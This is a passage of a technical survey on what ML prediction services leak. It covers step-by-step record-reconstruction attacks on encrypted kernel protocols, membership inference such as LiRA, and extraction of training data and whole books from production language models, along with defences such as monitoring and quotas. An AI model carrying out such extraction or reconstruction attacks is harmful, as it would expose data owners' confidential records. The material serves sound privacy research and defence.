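Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp compared this with a version that keeps the entire calculation encrypted and replaces the kernel with a polynomial. They used three measures of distance. The Jaccard distance, common in chemistry, is the share of two molecules' combined features that only one of them has. The errors are average differences from an unencrypted calculation.

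| Distance | Time, split protocol | Time, fully encrypted | Error, split protocol | Error, fully encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming | 38 s | 2,684 s | 0.00004% | 587,863% |
| Jaccard | 86 s | 48,677 s | 0.00286% | 145,803,473% |
| Euclidean | 45 s | 411 s | 1.754% | 59.206% |

With Hamming distances, the split protocol was about 70 times as fast as the fully encrypted version, but the encrypted version's polynomial was so inaccurate that its predictions were essentially random. A version accurate enough to use would have taken even longer.

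The tests also used only five training molecules and five test molecules. The security parameter was 80, meaning that breaking the encryption would take roughly 2⁸⁰ operations. Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp say that a real service would probably need a higher setting, and that they chose a low one to keep the fully encrypted version manageable. The 38 seconds is therefore a poor guide to the speed of a commercial service with thousands of records.

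### Reading the records from the distances

The split has a serious weakness, which Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp describe themselves. A client can submit the zero vector (a row with no features present) and then each unit vector (a row with exactly one feature present). The Hamming distance from the zero vector to a record is the number of ones in that record. The client can then work out the record's value at position i, because the unit vector for that position is one step closer to the record than the zero vector is if the value is 1, and one step further away if it is 0.

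For the three molecules, the client would receive these distances:

| Query | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000000 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 100000 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 010000 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 001000 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 000100 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 000010 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 000001 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

In the column for A, the distance drops below 3 for the first, second and fifth unit vectors, so A is 110010. In the column for B, it drops below 2 for the second and third, so B is 011000. In the column for C, it drops below 5 for all but the second, so C is 101111.

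The client then submits the three recovered molecules and receives their targets, 2, −1 and 1. The whole attack takes 10 queries. In general, recovering the records takes d + 1 queries and getting their targets takes n more, for a total of d + n + 1. If the model has a noise term, the last n answers give only approximate targets.

The number of queries needed to recover the records does not depend on the number of records. With 167 features, 168 queries would expose all of them, whether there are ten or ten thousand. The client follows the protocol throughout, so an honest-but-curious client can do this. The encryption also hides the queries, so the provider cannot notice that they look nothing like real molecules.

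The client can use ordinary queries. The Hamming distance between a query and a record equals the number of ones in the query, plus the number in the record, minus twice the number of positions where both have a 1. This equation is linear in the record's features, so the client can recover the record from any d + 1 queries that differ from each other in enough independent ways.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *TopoCryptoEEG*, tested the same idea on encrypted systems that identify people by their brain waves. The server stores a template of 32 numbers for each person and returns a score based on the squared distance between the template and a new recording. In simulations with ordinary recordings from a different person, 33 queries recovered the template in all 131 cases. The average error was below 0.2% on both datasets, and the worst was 1.6%. More queries reduced the error further.

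They propose that the server convert each recording into its 32 numbers under encryption, so the client never learns them. This wouldn't help a drug company that describes molecules by a public standard, such as the 167 MACCS keys that Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp used, because any client can compute those descriptions.

*Analysis of Biometric Authentication Protocols in the Blackbox Model* (2011) describes this problem in an encrypted identification system, where a dishonest server could recover a person's stored yes/no template bit by bit. The problem persists in recent designs. In *Batched Paillier-Based Hamming-Distance Computation over Binary Embeddings* (2026), Litchev and Ouyang present a fast encrypted search whose decrypted answer contains, for each position, the sum of the client's bit and the stored bit. The client can subtract its own bits, so a single query exposes every record that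 the server compares with it. Litchev and Ouyang state this openly and assume that the client is trustworthy, which may be reasonable if clients search their own data but not if a company sells predictions to competitors.

### Sending false similarities

Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp propose several ways to obscure the distances, including noise and dummy records. They see no need to protect the second exchange, in which the client sends s and receives two numbers, because those numbers give the client only the prediction and variance it asked for.

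This is correct for an honest-but-curious client. But the server receives s encrypted and cannot check that it came from a real molecule. The following attack is not in the paper but follows from its formulas.

Suppose a dishonest client sends the column (1, 0, 0), which would mean a similarity of 1 with A and 0 with B and C. The first number that comes back is A's weight, and the second is the top left entry of K⁻¹. Columns with two ones reveal the remaining entries. For the three molecules, six such columns are enough:

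| Column sent | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2.498 | 1.136 |
| (0, 1, 0) | −1.844 | 1.118 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.743 | 1.019 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.654 | 1.528 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 3.241 | 1.879 |
| (0, 1, 1) | −1.101 | 2.136 |

The first three rows give the weights and the diagonal of K⁻¹. The second number in the fourth row equals the diagonal entries for A and B plus twice their off-diagonal entry, so the off-diagonal entry is (1.528 − 1.136 − 1.118)/2 = −0.363. The same calculation gives −0.138 for A and C, and 0 for B and C.

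The client can now invert this table to get K, which contains the similarities 0.325, 0.135 and 0.044. Undoing the kernel gives distances of 3, 4 and 5 between the molecules, and multiplying K by the weights gives the targets. For n records, the attack takes n queries to recover the weights and n(n + 1)/2 in total to recover everything, or 500,500 for 1,000 records. A noise term does not prevent the attack, because r² changes only the diagonal of the recovered table, where the client can see it and subtract it.

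The distances between records do not determine their features. For example, flipping the first feature of every record would leave the distances unchanged. But the client would still know all the targets and which molecules resemble each other, without using any distances from the first exchange. Protecting only those distances would therefore leave much of the data exposed to a dishonest client.

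### Keeping the distances hidden

A provider can avoid both problems by never showing the client any intermediate values. *Practical Privacy-Preserving Gaussian Process Regression via Secret Sharing* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this by splitting every number into two random-looking parts that add up to the original. Two servers each calculate with one part, and a third supplies random numbers. Neither of the first two can learn the data unless they combine their parts, and the client can receive only the final mean and variance.

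The kernel is the hard part here too. The servers add a random number to the exponent, reveal the disguised exponent to each other, compute the exponential, then cancel the effect of the random number. Because the random number has a limited range, an extreme disguised exponent can slightly narrow down the true value. With Luo and colleagues' example settings, this happens at most one time in eight.

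Building a model from 80 records and making 20 predictions took about 7 seconds, compared with about 0.03 seconds without protection. With 300 records and 142 predictions, it took 97 seconds. The method assumes that all parties follow the protocol.

*Encrypted machine learning of molecular quantum properties* (Weinreich, von Rudorff and von Lilienfeld, 2022) describes a stricter system for chemistry, based on kernel ridge regression. The provider and the client calculate each prediction together by exchanging encrypted data, and neither sees the distances or the kernel values. The cryptography also protects against parties who break the protocol's rules, so a client could not feed in false similarities. The client receives one number per molecule, without its variance, which the researchers leave out because it could enable attacks.

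The encrypted predictions matched those of an unencrypted model almost exactly, but Weinreich and colleagues estimate that each one required about a million times as much computation. With 512 training molecules and a common chemical fingerprint, a single prediction required about 250 GB of network traffic. With a much longer description of each molecule, one prediction took an hour even with 128 training molecules. An encrypted neural network needed only about 1.3 seconds because its speed does not depend on the number of training records. However, its protection holds only if both parties follow the protocol.

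The time per prediction grows in proportion to the number of training molecules, so a client who knows how the system scales may also be able to estimate that number.

Hiding the intermediate values does not limit what the final answers reveal. In *Privacy-Preserving Fully Distributed Gaussian Process Regression*, Jang, Teranishi and colleagues (2025) state explicitly that when several parties train a model together, their protocol hides each party's contribution except what the combined result implies. Weinreich and colleagues are less consistent. They conclude that nobody can extract molecular information from the encrypted predictions alone, but elsewhere they say they cannot rule out an attack with specially designed queries, though they had found no example.

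The later attack by Barzilai and colleagues needs only predictions, but it used 500,000 queries. Each query to the encrypted chemistry service takes 250 GB of traffic, so that many would require 125 million GB. This would make such an attack impractical for now, but the protection will weaken as encrypted prediction becomes more efficient.

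## What do the outputs of classifiers and language models reveal?

Training usually makes a neural network more confident about the records it was trained on than about similar ones outside the training set, even though the network does not store its training records.

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. It labelled 99.94% of its training images correctly and 93.63% of unseen ones. Its confidence differed more, as shown by the loss, a standard measure equal to −ln(p), where p is the confidence score for the correct class. The average loss was 0.0032 on training images and 0.2272 on unseen ones, which corresponds to typical confidence scores of 99.7% and 79.7%.

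A model that does much better on its training records than on new ones is overfitted. Providers try to avoid this because customers pay for predictions on new inputs. But a model that isn't overfitted on average can still memorise unusual records. If a record looks nothing like the rest of its class, no general pattern predicts its label, so the model can only label it correctly by memorising it. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) cites a 2020 proof by Feldman that when data contain many rare cases, a model has to memorise some labels to come close to the best possible accuracy. Experiments in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that records far from the centre of their class are particularly exposed, even in models that are not overfitted.

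### Thresholds and shadow models

The simplest membership test, which Yeom and colleagues proposed in 2018, takes one query. The attacker submits a record with a known label, calculates the loss, and concludes that the record was in the training set if the loss is below a threshold. This works badly on easy records, because any good model will have a low loss on a clear photograph of a typical truck, whether or not it was trained on that photograph.

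Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, had already developed a more elaborate attack. They tested it on models they had built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, without knowing which algorithms the services used. It has four steps:

1. The attacker collects data resembling the target's training data and uses the same service to train several "shadow models" on it.
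2. The attacker submits records to each shadow model, some from its training set and some not, and stores the confidence scores.
3. For each class, the attacker trains a classifier to tell the two groups of scores apart.
4. The attacker submits the candidate record to the target and gives the resulting scores to the classifier for that record's class.

An attacker without suitable data can generate some by searching for inputs that the target classifies with high confidence.

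On hospital discharge records from Texas, the attack was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, calculate from the published results that it flagged about 39% of non-members as well as 86% of members. If only one candidate in ten is a member, about 80% of the records such an attack flags are false alarms.

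### A likelihood-ratio test

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues published the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which adjusts for how easy each record is to predict. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the candidate record and half without it, and checks which half's outputs on that record are more like the target model's.

The attack first converts the confidence score p for the correct class into ln(p / (1 − p)). This spreads out scores close to 1, and the converted scores roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the converted scores from the models trained with the record and another to those from the models trained without it. The likelihood ratio is the height of the first curve at the target's converted score, divided by the height of the second at the same point.

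Suppose the target returns a confidence of 0.99 for each of two images, and every curve has a standard deviation of 1. Each image's converted score is ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.595.

| | Unusual image | Typical image |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of models trained with the image | 5 | 5 |
| Average score of models trained without it | 1 | 4.5 |
| Height of the "with" curve at 4.595 | 0.3675 | 0.3675 |
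| Height of the "without" curve at 4.595 | 0.000623 | 0.3971 |
| Likelihood ratio | 590 | 0.93 |

A simple threshold would treat the two images alike, because the target model assigns both the same confidence. The likelihood-ratio test flags only the unusual image, because a model trained without that image would score it this high just 0.016% of the time. An "offline" version of the attack needs less computation because it uses this percentage alone, so the attacker does not have to train models with the candidate.

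The attacker's confidence also depends on how common members are among the candidates. A ratio of 590 multiplies the odds of membership by 590. The probability that the unusual image is a member rises from 50% to 99.8% if half the candidates are members, and from 1% to 86% if one in a hundred is.

### Why average accuracy is misleading

An attack can expose many training records even when its average accuracy is close to chance. For example, an attack that identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses at random on everything else would be right 50.25% of the time when tested on equal numbers of members and non-members. If the training set contained 100,000 molecules, the attacker would still have confirmed 1,000 of them.

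Researchers therefore report an attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it flags) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags). Another common measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random member gets a higher membership score than a random non-member. Like accuracy, it is an average and can rank attacks in the wrong order. On the CIFAR-10 network described above, the single-threshold attack had an AUC of 60.0%, compared with 55.6% for offline LiRA. But when Jebreel and Sánchez allowed a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, the threshold attack found 0.097% of the members, no better than chance, while offline LiRA found 3.3%.

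The full version of LiRA did better. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

| Images | Training method | Accuracy on unseen images | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Members found at 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Setup from the original LiRA study | 93.6% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 0.25% |
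| CIFAR-10 | Same measures, starting from a pretrained network | 97.0% | 0.52% | 0.065% |
| CIFAR-100 | Setup from the original LiRA study | 69.3% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Stronger measures against overfitting | 68.2% | 3.1% | 0.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | Same measures, starting from a pretrained network | 83.6% | 2.4% | 0.27% |

The measures against overfitting included random changes to the training images and a penalty on large weights. They greatly reduced leakage with little or no loss of accuracy, and starting from a pretrained network improved accuracy as well.

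These figures assume conditions that favor the attacker, with 256 shadow models trained on data from the same source as the target's and a threshold chosen from the target's scores on its own members. A real attacker could not choose the threshold that way. Jebreel and Sánchez also tried setting it from the shadow models alone, aiming for 0.001% false positives. On the CIFAR-10 models with stronger measures against overfitting, the actual false-positive rate averaged 0.033%. On average, 91% of the flagged images were members if one candidate in ten was a member, and 67% if one in a hundred was.

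Some published results are higher. The highest true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives that Jebreel and colleagues tabulate is 33.2%, for LiRA on the Texas hospital data. They could not determine whether that model was overfitted.

### Do researchers overstate the threat?

Jebreel and colleagues think so. They reviewed 13 attacks on classifiers, which researchers had tested on various datasets, for a total of 61 combinations. They then checked how many met conditions that they consider necessary for a real threat:

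- The model is not overfitted, meaning that its accuracy is at most 10 percentage points higher on training records than on unseen ones. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge, 10 met this condition.
- The model's accuracy is within 5% of the best available. This was true of 12 out of 50.
- At least 95% of flagged records are members when one candidate in ten is a member. This was true of 16 out of 61.
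- The attack is affordable. Eight of the 13 attacks had high costs, usually because the attacker had to train several additional models.

No combination met all four. One attack on a model of handwritten digits failed only on cost, because it needed 50 additional models.

A fifth condition is that the attacker must know that the training set covers the whole population. Jebreel and colleagues argue that the attacker otherwise can't infer someone's diagnosis with certainty, because the matching record might belong to someone else. But if the training set covers everyone, membership is not secret. They conclude that these attacks do not justify the accuracy lost to differential privacy, and that regulators could consider relaxing their requirements.

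This last argument is weaker when membership itself is the secret. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge this for data such as records from an addiction treatment program, and it is also true of a drug company's molecules. Their other conditions don't fit the drug company's case very well either. They consider an attack disproportionate if it costs as much as training the target model, but a competitor would compare its cost with that of the laboratory data, which can be far higher. A competitor might also be satisfied with a list of molecules of which only two-thirds are correct.

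In *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026) describe membership inference as the simplest meaningful privacy attack, which makes it a useful warning of more serious leaks such as reconstruction. They also cite a 2020 study by Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, which found that exposure varies enormously between records, so an auditor should test the most exposed record rather than a random one.

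Both sides appeal to the same standard in European data-protection law, which covers the means an attacker is "reasonably likely" to use. Jebreel and colleagues argue that this excludes attacks that require hundreds of shadow models. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) instead treats the standard as a reason to focus on the members an attacker can identify with confidence, even if they are few.

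Membership inference attacks often flag different records when the attacker retrains the shadow models. Jebreel and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust any single result, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, take it as a sign that each attack misses members that another would find. By combining several attacks, each run several times, they found five times as many CIFAR-10 members as the best single attack did at a 0.1% false positive rate.

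It seems reasonable to conclude that one flagged record is weak evidence that the record was in the training set, and that one unsuccessful attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. The review makes a good case that most records in a large, well-trained classifier face little risk, but it does not show that unusual records, such as the rare active compounds in drug screening, are safe. It leaves language models to future work.

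### Labels and single tokens

A provider could hide the confidence scores and return only the label, but an attacker can partly get around this by submitting altered copies of the candidate record. If the label stays the same under many small changes, the record probably lies far from the boundary between classes, as training records tend to. Choquette-Choo and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2021. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the attacker submits shifted versions of an image and passes the returned labels to a classifier trained with the help of a shadow model. A label contains less information than a confidence score, so the attacker needs more queries.

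Language models can leak in a similar way. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson et al., 2026) studies models trained by on-policy distillation. A "student" model writes an answer to a question, and a "teacher" model that also has a reference answer supplies its probabilities for each next token. The student learns to match those probabilities. This could seem like a safe way to use private data, because the student never receives the reference answer, which might be a confidential clinical note.

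Lu and colleagues trained 15 small models as targets, five each for mathematics, medical questions and programming. They tested each model on 512 records from its training set and 512 records outside it. The attacker already has a question and its reference answer, and wants to know whether they were in the training set.

The attacker has the target model write eight answers and looks up the probability it gives to each token. The attacker then compares these with the probabilities that eight reference models, trained on similar data without the candidate example, give to the same tokens. If the target's probability is higher than all eight, the token counts as evidence that the candidate was in the target's training data. Otherwise, it counts slightly against. In one of the mathematics tests, only 7% of tokens counted as evidence of membership, which helps explain why attacks that average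 over all tokens miss the signal.

The attack's average AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best earlier attack on each target. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack found between 21% and 74% of members, depending on the target.

The researchers then removed access to the probabilities, so the attacker could only submit the beginning of an answer and check whether the model's top choice for the next token matched the one in the answer. The AUC fell to between 0.660 and 0.854, and the attack found 8% to 41% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If one candidate in ten were a member, between 48% and 82% of the flagged records would be members. This is below the review's 95% standard, but it is a lot of information to get from yes-or-no answers.

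The attacker in these tests knows the provider's starting model, the teacher and the student's training method, and has similar data. When the reference models for the mathematics targets used a different collection of problems, the AUC of the attack version with probabilities fell from 0.83–0.93 to 0.72–0.88.

### Text recovered from production language models

A language model can also output its training text directly, which is a form of reconstruction. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT.

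Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied only a short passage from the start of each book. Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of the book's words that the model reproduced in order, counting only nearly exact passages with at least 100 matching words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

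| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorised more than it produced.

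Most of the other attempts recovered far less. Ahmed and colleagues tried 13 books, 11 of them under copyright, and recall was usually 10% or lower, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced over 94% of four books. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

Newer models have replaced all four, so these figures do not measure what current services leak. The books are also famous and appear in several widely used training collections. A confidential document that appears only once in the training data may be much harder to recover.

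### From membership inference to reconstruction

Levi and Dagan worked out how reliable a membership test must be for an attacker to reconstruct training data by running it on every plausible record.

Suppose the provider draws n training records at random from a list of n²/δ candidates, where δ is a small number, the acceptable chance of error. The test flags a fraction q of the training records on average, and its false-positive rate is at most about δ²/n². Levi and Dagan proved that an attacker who tests the whole list will, with probability about 1 − δ, flag only training records. If δ is much smaller than q, the attacker recovers roughly nq records on average.

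The central step is to multiply the number of candidates, n²/δ, by the false-positive rate, δ²/n², which shows that the expected number of false alarms is at most δ.

For 1,000 training records and δ = 0.01, the list has 100 million candidates, and the test must flag no more than about one non-member in 10 billion. The false-positive rate of 0.001% in the LiRA experiments is 100,000 times as high. At that rate, the attacker would get about 1,000 false alarms and, even with the best true-positive rate in the table above (4.6%), only 46 genuine records. Current membership tests on classifiers are therefore far too imprecise to search a list of this size, although a shorter list would produce fewer false alarms.

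The attacker in the theorem also has unusual advantages. The attacker designs the training distribution, knows its parameters, and has the complete list of candidates. The test must achieve the required error rates on that distribution.

In a second result, Levi and Dagan removed the need to test every possible record. They studied a simple learning problem with a convex loss, which has no misleading local minima. They proved that for every learning method that is accurate on all data distributions, there is some distribution on which an attacker can efficiently recover a constant fraction of the training records, even if the number of possible records is exponentially large. The attacker decodes the records from the model's fitted parameters, which a prediction API hides. The proof also requires the number of features to grow at least as fast as n⁸, where n is the number of training records.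 Ignoring constants, that is 10²⁴ features for 1,000 records.

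## How many queries does an attack need, and what does that number prove?

The usual way to estimate how many queries an attack needs is to divide the number of unknown parameters in the model by the number of equations each answer supplies. Logistic regression is the simplest case, because each confidence score gives one linear equation in the model's d + 1 parameters. The minimum for an exact copy is therefore d + 1 queries. These counts assume exact answers, and noise increases the number of queries needed.

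### Counting equations

When the equations are not linear, dividing the number of unknowns by the number of values in each answer gives only a rough guide to the queries needed. Tramèr and colleagues copied a classifier with five classes and 105 features, which has 5 × 106 = 530 unknowns. Each answer contained five probabilities, so the estimate is 106 queries. The smallest number they report is 265, which produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test records.

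A small neural network trained on the same data had 2,225 unknowns, which suggests that an attack needs 445 queries. But with 1,112 queries, the copy still disagreed with the original on 5.7% of randomly chosen inputs, and with 11,125 it disagreed on 0.01%. The first 1,112 answers already supplied more equations than unknowns, so the later ones may mainly have made a solution easier to find.

For Barzilai and colleagues' attack on kernel regression, the proved bound, the result of the simple division and the number of queries used all differ. The table shows all three for models trained on 500 images.

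| | CIFAR-10 | celebA |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image (d) | 3,072 | 12,288 |
| Outputs per answer (C) | 10 | 40 |
| Proved bound, n(d + 2) | 1,537,000 | 6,145,000 |
| Count using all outputs, n(d + C)/C | 154,100 | 154,100 |
| Queries used | 500,000 | 162,770 |
| Good reconstructions, Laplace kernel | 77.0% | 57.0% |

The proof treats each output as a separate model, so it does not use the fact that all ten CIFAR-10 outputs depend on the same 500 images. If every output supplies a useful equation, each query gives C equations in n(d + C) unknowns, and about n(d + C)/C queries would give as many equations as unknowns. Barzilai and colleagues expect the true requirement to be closer to this lower count, but they have not proved it. The celebA attack supports this expectation, since it recovered more than half of the faces well with about 1/38 of the queries the proof calls for.

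They also found that reconstructions improved steadily with more queries, with no sharp threshold below which the attack failed. An attacker who will accept blurred images, or only some of the images, can therefore stop early.

An attacker who knows roughly what the data look like can also reduce the number of unknowns. Real photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, so a shorter list of numbers can describe each one quite well. When Barzilai and colleagues shortened the list by some factor, they could cut queries by a similar factor and get reconstructions of similar quality.

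### A thousand molecules

Suppose a drug company's model stores 1,000 molecules, each described by 167 yes/no features. The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on what the service returns.

| What each answer contains | What the client recovers | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distance to every record | All features | 168 |
| Exact distances and a prediction | All features and targets | 1,168 |
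| One prediction | All features and weights | about 169,000 |

The first two rows use the unit-vector attack that Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp describe. The last row applies the n(d + 2) bound, which is only a rough guide here because its proof does not cover yes/no features.

The attack in the first row needs about a thousandth as many queries as the one in the last row, but the client receives almost the same amount of data in both cases. In the first row, each of the 168 answers contains 1,000 distances, for a total of 168,000 numbers. A limit on queries therefore does little to restrict the data a client receives if each answer is very long.

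### Planning the attack

An attacker can often save queries by copying the model first and then attacking the copy. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a face recogniser trained on photographs of 40 people. A model inversion search run directly on the service took about 20,600 queries per face, or about 800,000 for all 40.

In one experiment, researchers collected 41,216 answers from the service in a single batch, used them to fit a copy of the model, and ran all 40 face searches on the copy without contacting the service again. The resulting faces looked the same as those obtained from the original model. Copying takes about as many queries as attacking two people directly, so it saves queries only if the attacker wants more than two faces.

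The saving may be larger than this, because Tramèr and colleagues give 41,216 as the number of equations in one place and as the number of queries in another. Each answer contained 40 probabilities, so about 1,000 queries would have supplied that many equations.

If 41,216 is the number of equations, the attacker had only a tenth as many equations as the model had unknowns (412,160), too few to recover the model exactly. But the approximate copy's probabilities differed from the original's by only about 0.001, which was close enough for the inversion attack.

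Membership inference also needs fewer queries if the attacker decides in advance which records are worth testing. In *Discard the Dross and Select the Essential*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) rank the candidate records before sending any to the service. They train reference models with and without each candidate and calculate how much the average loss on that record rises when it is left out. A large rise suggests that an attacker will be able to tell clearly from the target model's answer whether it trained on that record.

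The test used 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, half of which were in the target's training set. The goal was to find 500 of the training photographs with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, needed 10,612 queries when it went through the photographs in random order, but 1,030 when it started from the top of the ranking.

These figures make the attack look somewhat easier than it would be in practice. The researchers used the true answers to ensure that half of every tested set were members, which a real attacker could not do. If members were rarer, finding 500 of them would take more queries. The ranking also requires extra models. The default is 128 pairs, although a single pair worked nearly as well. In the top fifth of the ranking, LiRA's AUC was 0.961 with one pair and 0.976 with 128.

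### Why a known attack cannot show that a service is safe

The attack succeeds with 10,612 queries, but not all of them are necessary, because the ranked version of the same attack succeeds with fewer. The number of queries in a known attack is therefore only an upper limit on what an attacker needs. To show that its service is safe, a provider needs a lower limit that holds for every possible attack.

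In the simple attack on the 1,000 molecules, the 168 queries that reveal the features also return 168 predictions, which the client in the table ignores. Once the client knows the records, each independent prediction gives a linear equation in the 1,000 weights, so a client that keeps the early predictions may need as few as 1,000 queries in total instead of 1,168.

Reading the features offers the larger saving. The distance between two rows of 167 binary features is a whole number from 0 to 167, so its 168 possible values convey at most 7.4 bits. A record contains 167 bits, and dividing 167 by 7.4 gives 22.6, so no method can read every possible record in fewer than 23 queries each.

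Mathematicians have studied the gap between 23 and 168 as a puzzle about coins. Some of n coins are fake. Real coins all have one known weight and fake coins another, so weighing a group tells you how many fakes it contains. The problem is to find all the fakes in as few weighings as possible, with every group chosen in advance.

Weighing n coins one at a time takes n weighings, but three weighings are enough to find the fakes among four coins a, b, c and d. The groups to weigh are abc, abd and acd. Coin a is in all three groups and each of the others is in two, so the three results add up to an odd number only if a is fake. Subtracting a's contribution from each result gives the number of fakes in each of the pairs bc, bd and cd, which is enough to identify the rest.

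Each feature corresponds to a coin, and each query after the first to a weighing. The client first submits the zero vector, whose distance from the record is the record's number of ones. From each later distance, it can then calculate how many of those ones are in positions where the query also has a one. For a record of four features, the client can submit 0000, 1110, 1101 and 1011. If the distances are 2, 1, 3 and 1, the record shares 2, 1 and 2 ones with the last three queries. These counts add up to 5, which is twice the record's number of ones plus the first feature, so the first feature is 1. The client can then work out the other three features from the same counts, which gives 1010.

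This saves only one query out of five, but the advantage grows with the number of features. *On the Metric Dimension of Cartesian Products of Graphs*, by Cáceres, Hernando and colleagues, explains that the smallest number of distances and the smallest number of weighings differ by at most one. It also describes a scheme by Lindström that handles 192 coins in 63 weighings. A more finely adjusted version, which Lu and Ye (2020) turn into an algorithm in *A bridge between the minimal doubly resolving set problem in (folded) hypercubes*, handles 167 coins in 58 weighings, or 59 queries with the zero vector added.

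A client could therefore read all 167 features of all 1,000 molecules with 59 queries. A provider that knew only the simple attack might have limited each client to 100 queries and believed its records were safe.

The number of queries probably can't fall from 59 to 23. Most records are close to the average distance from any given query, so the answer usually conveys much less than 7.4 bits. *On the metric dimension of Cartesian powers of a graph* (2017) gives a lower bound for queries chosen in advance, which approaches 2n/log₂n as the number of features, n, grows. For 167 features, that formula gives about 45, though it is only approximate at this size. The exact minimum is unknown for almost all large n. Even for 14 features, where Lindström's method needs 10 queries, Lu and Ye report that earlier computer searches had found a set of 9 that works.

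The floor of 23 also assumes that the client has no idea what the molecules are. Suppose it has a list of 100 million candidates and knows that every record is on the list. Three distances have at most 168³, or 4.7 million, possible combinations, which is too few to tell the candidates apart. Four distances have almost 800 million, so the floor drops from 23 queries to 4.

For a service that returns only predictions, the gap between the limits is wider. If each answer has six decimals and carries at most 20 bits, identifying 1,000 arbitrary rows of 167 features takes at least about 8,000 queries. If the rows come from the list of 100 million candidates, it takes at least about 900. These are lower bounds, so an attack with so few queries may not exist, but the count of 169,000 does not rule one out.

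### The price of an attack

Google's minimum price in 2016 was $0.50 per 1,000 queries. At that price, 169,000 queries would have cost $84.50, and the 500,000 queries in the CIFAR-10 attack would have cost $250. Copying the face recogniser would have cost at most $21, compared with $400 for attacking all 40 people directly. BigML charged between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the subscription.

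These are old prices, but a provider can calculate what it would have to charge to make an attack unprofitable. Eli Lilly's estimate of over $1 billion for data on hundreds of thousands of molecules works out at more than $1,000 per molecule, so the data on 1,000 molecules might be worth $1 million. The table shows the price per query at which an attack would cost $1 million.

| Attack on 1,000 molecules | Queries | Price per query for a total of $1 million |
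|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 169,000 | $5.92 |
| Distances, unit vectors | 168 | $5,952 |
| Distances, coin weighing | 59 | $16,949 |

Few customers would pay even the first of these prices for a computer's estimate of one property of one molecule. The last two rows also show how quickly a price based on a known attack can become too low.

Time is not much of an obstacle either. Amazon's service took about 0.1 seconds per answer in 2016, so 169,000 queries sent one after another would have taken under five hours, and 500,000 about 14 hours. The encrypted service that returns distances is slower, at the 38 seconds for five molecules that Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp measured. At that rate, 168 queries would take about 21 minutes, and 59 queries about 8 minutes. Both would take longer with 1,000 training records.

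### Quotas and monitoring

A quota can add much more time than slow answers do. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, an attack that needs 169,000 would take 169 days. But in the kernel attack, the attacker chooses the queries in advance, so they can split them among several accounts and combine the answers. With ten accounts, the attack would take 17 days. The same quota would not delay an attack that needs 59 queries, and it would seriously inconvenience an honest customer who wanted predictions for a library of a million compounds.

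The provider can also look for suspicious queries. Ko, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *PrivMon*, a monitor for image classifiers that return only labels. Attacks on these classifiers usually send many slightly different versions of the same image. The monitor converts each incoming image into a list of features, compares it with the 5,000 most recent queries from all users, and refuses to answer if the two closest matches are too similar to it.

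Some membership attacks alter an image step by step until its label changes, which takes thousands of queries. The monitor could detect these attacks after two queries, and it reduced their success to about 50%, the same as guessing. It was less effective against attacks that use a few shifted or rotated copies of each image. On CIFAR-100, the shifted-copy attack's success fell from 91.6% to 73.9%, and the monitor also refused 4.5% of ordinary queries.

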